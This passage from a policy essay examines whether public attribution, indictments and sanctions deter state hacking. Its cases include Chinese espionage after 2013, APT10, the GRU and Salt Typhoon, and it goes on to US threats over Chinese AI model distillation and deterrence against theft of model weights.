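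The result depends on several simplifications, the most important being that the model has only one suspect. It also covers a single round, and the victim never accuses a suspect it knows to be innocent. The attacker's vulnerability is fixed in the model, although a government can change it, for example by passing a sanctions law.

### Why better detection can weaken deterrence

In the early 2000s, hackers stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from US military networks in a campaign later called Titan Rain. The United States did not retaliate, and Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives the difficulty of attribution as the reason. The article explains a model from *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020). In the model, a defender faces several possible attackers, sees an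 unreliable clue about who was responsible, and wants to punish only the guilty party.

In this invented example, states A and B each attack 100 times a year, and some attacks leave a trace that looks like A's work. Punishing the wrong state harms the defender four times as much as punishing the right one helps it, so the defender punishes A only when it is at least 80% sure that A was responsible.

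| | A's attacks that leave the trace | B's attacks that leave it | Chance that A did it | Does the defender punish A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old sensors | 50 | 5 | 91% | Yes |
| Old sensors, but B attacks four times as often | 50 | 20 | 71% | No |
| New sensors | 60 | 25 | 71% | No |

In the second row, B's extra attacks protect A by making it less suspect. Baliga and colleagues call this a complementarity, because aggression by one attacker encourages the others. In the third row, the new sensors catch more attacks by both states but don't show which state is responsible. A faced punishment for half its attacks under the old sensors and now faces none, so it has a reason to attack more. The defender will again be 80% sure that A is responsible only when A attacks about two-thirds more often.

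The example works only because the defender cannot tell the new detections from the old ones. If it could, it could go on punishing A as before. Baliga and colleagues accordingly find that some improvements, such as fewer false alarms, do strengthen deterrence.

They also warn against pursuing too much certainty. Suppose A carried out 85 of 100 detected attacks, and the defender punishes it for all 100. A new forensic test then proves A's guilt in 40 cases. A carried out 45 of the other 60, or 75%, which is too low for the defender to punish it for those. The defender therefore punishes A for 40 of its attacks instead of 85. It may well prefer the test because it avoids 15 wrongful punishments, but the test weakens deterrence against A.

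Deterrence improves if the defender can commit to a retaliation policy in advance, but not if the policy is to retaliate more after every clue. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the three researchers' essay for general readers, recommends aggressive retaliation when the source of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't. Their model deals with retaliation, and mistaken retaliation usually does more harm than a mistaken statement. The model applies to naming a state mainly when the naming is meant to lead to a penalty.

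For AI developers, accidents such as the Hugging Face breach may have a similar effect, because each one makes it slightly less likely that any particular state was behind the next unexplained break-in.

### Chinese commercial espionage after 2013

Mandiant exposed APT1 as a Chinese army unit in February 2013, and on 19 May 2014 the United States charged five of the unit's officers with stealing from American companies and a trade union. China denied the charges and suspended its participation in a joint working group on cybersecurity. In 2015 President Obama authorized sanctions for hacking, and that summer the press reported that his officials were preparing to use them against Chinese companies. On 25 September 2015, Obama and President Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the commercial advantage of its companies.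 The agreement did not cover espionage for political or military purposes.

Nine months later the security company FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, published *Red Line Drawn* (2016). The company had reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It counted 262 network compromises since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. Reuters reported that the number had fallen by about 90% in two years.

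The agreement can't have started the decline, which FireEye dated from mid-2014, more than a year earlier. The indictments fit that date better, and Egloff and Smeets credit them with speeding up the talks and making hacking a priority for the two presidents. But FireEye also pointed to changes inside China, where Xi was fighting corruption in the army and bringing its hackers under central control. The formal military reorganisation began only at the end of 2015, too late to explain the start of the decline, although officers may have cut back on unauthorised work before then.

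The hackers had also become harder to detect. FireEye reported that the remaining attacks were more focused, and that 13 groups had still broken into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan since the agreement. CrowdStrike detected attempts against seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies within about three weeks of the agreement. In December 2018, American prosecutors accused two Chinese men of working with the Ministry of State Security on a hacking campaign that began around 2014. Their group, APT10, allegedly broke into companies that run computer systems for others and through them reached clients in at least 12 countries. A security firm watching the clients' networks could easily miss an intruder who came in that way, so some of the fall in FireEye's count may reflect a change of method.

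Edwards and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the fall in hacking might show a vulnerable attacker backing down when blamed. By November 2018, however, the NSA's Rob Joyce was saying that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The pressure probably reduced the hacking for a while, since concealment alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall in the counts. But a public accusation, criminal charges, the threat of sanctions and a planned summit all came within three years, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

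### Later indictments, sanctions and disclosures

Egloff and Smeets cite *Named but Hardly Shamed*, a 2020 Columbia University study, as one of the few attempts to measure the effects of naming. The study examined nine hacking groups after public disclosures about them. It concluded that if the disclosures were meant to deter similar behaviour, "they unequivocally failed". But the groups did pause their operations, which suggests that disclosure caused friction.

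Even the pauses are hard to interpret, because a group that reads a report about its servers will replace them, and analysts who were following those servers will lose sight of it. The group may then look inactive until someone recognises it again. Nine groups is also a small sample, and governments and companies don't choose at random which groups to expose.

Indictments do not appear to have stopped GRU hacking either. In July 2018 the United States charged 12 GRU officers over the hacking of the 2016 election. One of them, Anatoliy Kovalev, was charged again in October 2020, with five other officers, over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks. According to the second indictment, that conspiracy continued until October 2019, more than a year after the first charges.

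Sanctions can freeze the money of a company that trades abroad, but a firm whose customers are Chinese intelligence agencies has little to freeze. The US Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe in January 2025 for its part in Salt Typhoon. When 23 agencies named the same company that August, they listed internet addresses that the hackers had used as late as June 2025. The campaign evidently continued after the sanctions, though this doesn't prove that Sichuan Juxinhe was still involved, because other companies also worked on it.

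None of this rules out deterrence. There might have been more intrusions without the charges and sanctions, and an intrusion that a state decided against leaves no trace. But there is very little evidence that naming alone will stop a determined intelligence service.

### China's accusations against the United States

China makes public attributions too, as Rupp (2024) notes in *Striking the Right Balance*. In September 2022 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. They described 41 hacking tools and matched most of them to NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. They also reported that the intruders worked during American office hours and took American holidays off.

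The accusation may well be true. Western companies rely on the same kinds of evidence, and the university is an obvious target for American intelligence. The leak makes the tools weaker evidence, since anyone could have used them afterwards, but the working hours are a separate clue. The Chinese report contained far more technical detail than Anthropic's account of GTG-1002.

Other Chinese claims were weaker. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA employees and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games, but published little evidence linking them to the attacks. When DeepSeek reported large attacks on its services in January 2025, the Chinese security company Qi An Xin told state television that the password-guessing attempts had all come from addresses in the United States, but those addresses show only where the servers were.

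An outsider can test both governments' claims by asking whether anyone else can check the hashes, whether the accuser has considered a false flag, and whether people with different interests have reached the same conclusion from their own data. She should also ask which part of the claim the evidence supports, because both governments tend to give good evidence of the intrusion but poor evidence of the order behind it. In an article published by EU Cyber Direct, Rupp urges states to explain why an operation matters and why they are naming the culprit, even when they must withhold some evidence.

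Several researchers want an independent body to attribute intrusions. According to a University of Oxford summary of his article, Florian Egloff thinks that attributions by states and companies often lack transparency and that trust requires international institutions. RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (2017) proposed a consortium of technical and policy experts from universities and companies, with no government members. Microsoft made a related proposal the same year, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

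The main difficulty for a cyber attribution body would be getting evidence. Nuclear inspectors can enter buildings under a treaty, but this body would depend on victims to hand over their logs, which AI developers have been reluctant to do even after accidents. Without government members, it would also have no right to see secret intelligence, so it would struggle to show who ordered an intrusion. An accused state could dismiss a panel made up mostly of Western experts. Even so, a second opinion on the technical evidence would help smaller countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese accounts.

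### The threat of sanctions over distillation

In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" if Chinese AI companies carried out covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). American companies need a licence to supply certain goods to foreign organisations on the Entity List. China's Commerce Ministry called the threats "a typical form of AI hegemony" and said they had no factual or legal grounds (Arain, 2026, *China urges US to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies*).

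American officials also raised the matter privately that month, at meetings with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment. The public advisory followed in September, about two weeks before Xi was due in Washington, so it may have been meant partly as leverage.

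The government was slow to impose the penalties it had threatened. By mid-October it had put no Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). On 17 November the Commerce Department answered Reuters' questions by pointing to earlier statements, including Bessent's. The threat also meant less to Z.AI than to the other companies, because the department had already put it on the list in January 2025, when it was usually called Zhipu, for other reasons. The agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling American models until mid-2026.

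Other measures may have had more effect. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American developers' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

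These accounts are anonymous, and a company that is behind schedule may have a motive to blame Washington. If they are right, they fit the advice of Edwards and colleagues to reduce what an attacker gains. The safeguards make distillation less productive whether or not anyone is embarrassed by it. The computing rule covers companies headquartered in China regardless of what they have done, so it isn't a punishment for distillation. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the safeguards to slow updates to existing models soon and the rule to affect the large training runs behind new ones.

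One sign that the accusations themselves mattered is that Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data, a person familiar with the discussions told Reuters. Companies that want foreign customers and computing power have much more to lose from being named than an intelligence service does.

### The price of stolen weights

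In the earlier example, a state that wanted Aldergate's research notes would hold back if the chance of blame was above 15%. Suppose the weights of Aldergate's best model are worth $5 billion to the same state, and blame would still cost it $2 billion. The state would then gain from the theft even if it were certain to be publicly blamed, so better attribution couldn't deter it.

The problem is worse when a state steals model weights, because it needs to copy them only once. Naming the state afterwards doesn't get the weights back, and it can easily promise to stop when it already has what it wanted. The pressure on China before 2015, by contrast, concerned a hacking programme that had run for years, which China could reduce to avoid further penalties.

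The $5 billion figure is invented and may be far too high. A model can lose much of its value within a year as better ones appear, and stolen weights are worth less to a state that lacks advanced chips or can distil the model instead. If the weights were worth only $1 billion, a 50% chance of blame would be enough to deter the theft.

The penalty could be larger too, but the United States has to keep some of it in reserve. If it imposed its harshest sanctions on Chinese developers for distillation, it would have little left to deter a Chinese intelligence service from taking the weights. The 2015 agreement would be a poor basis for a complaint, since a government could say it took the model for its army rather than its companies.
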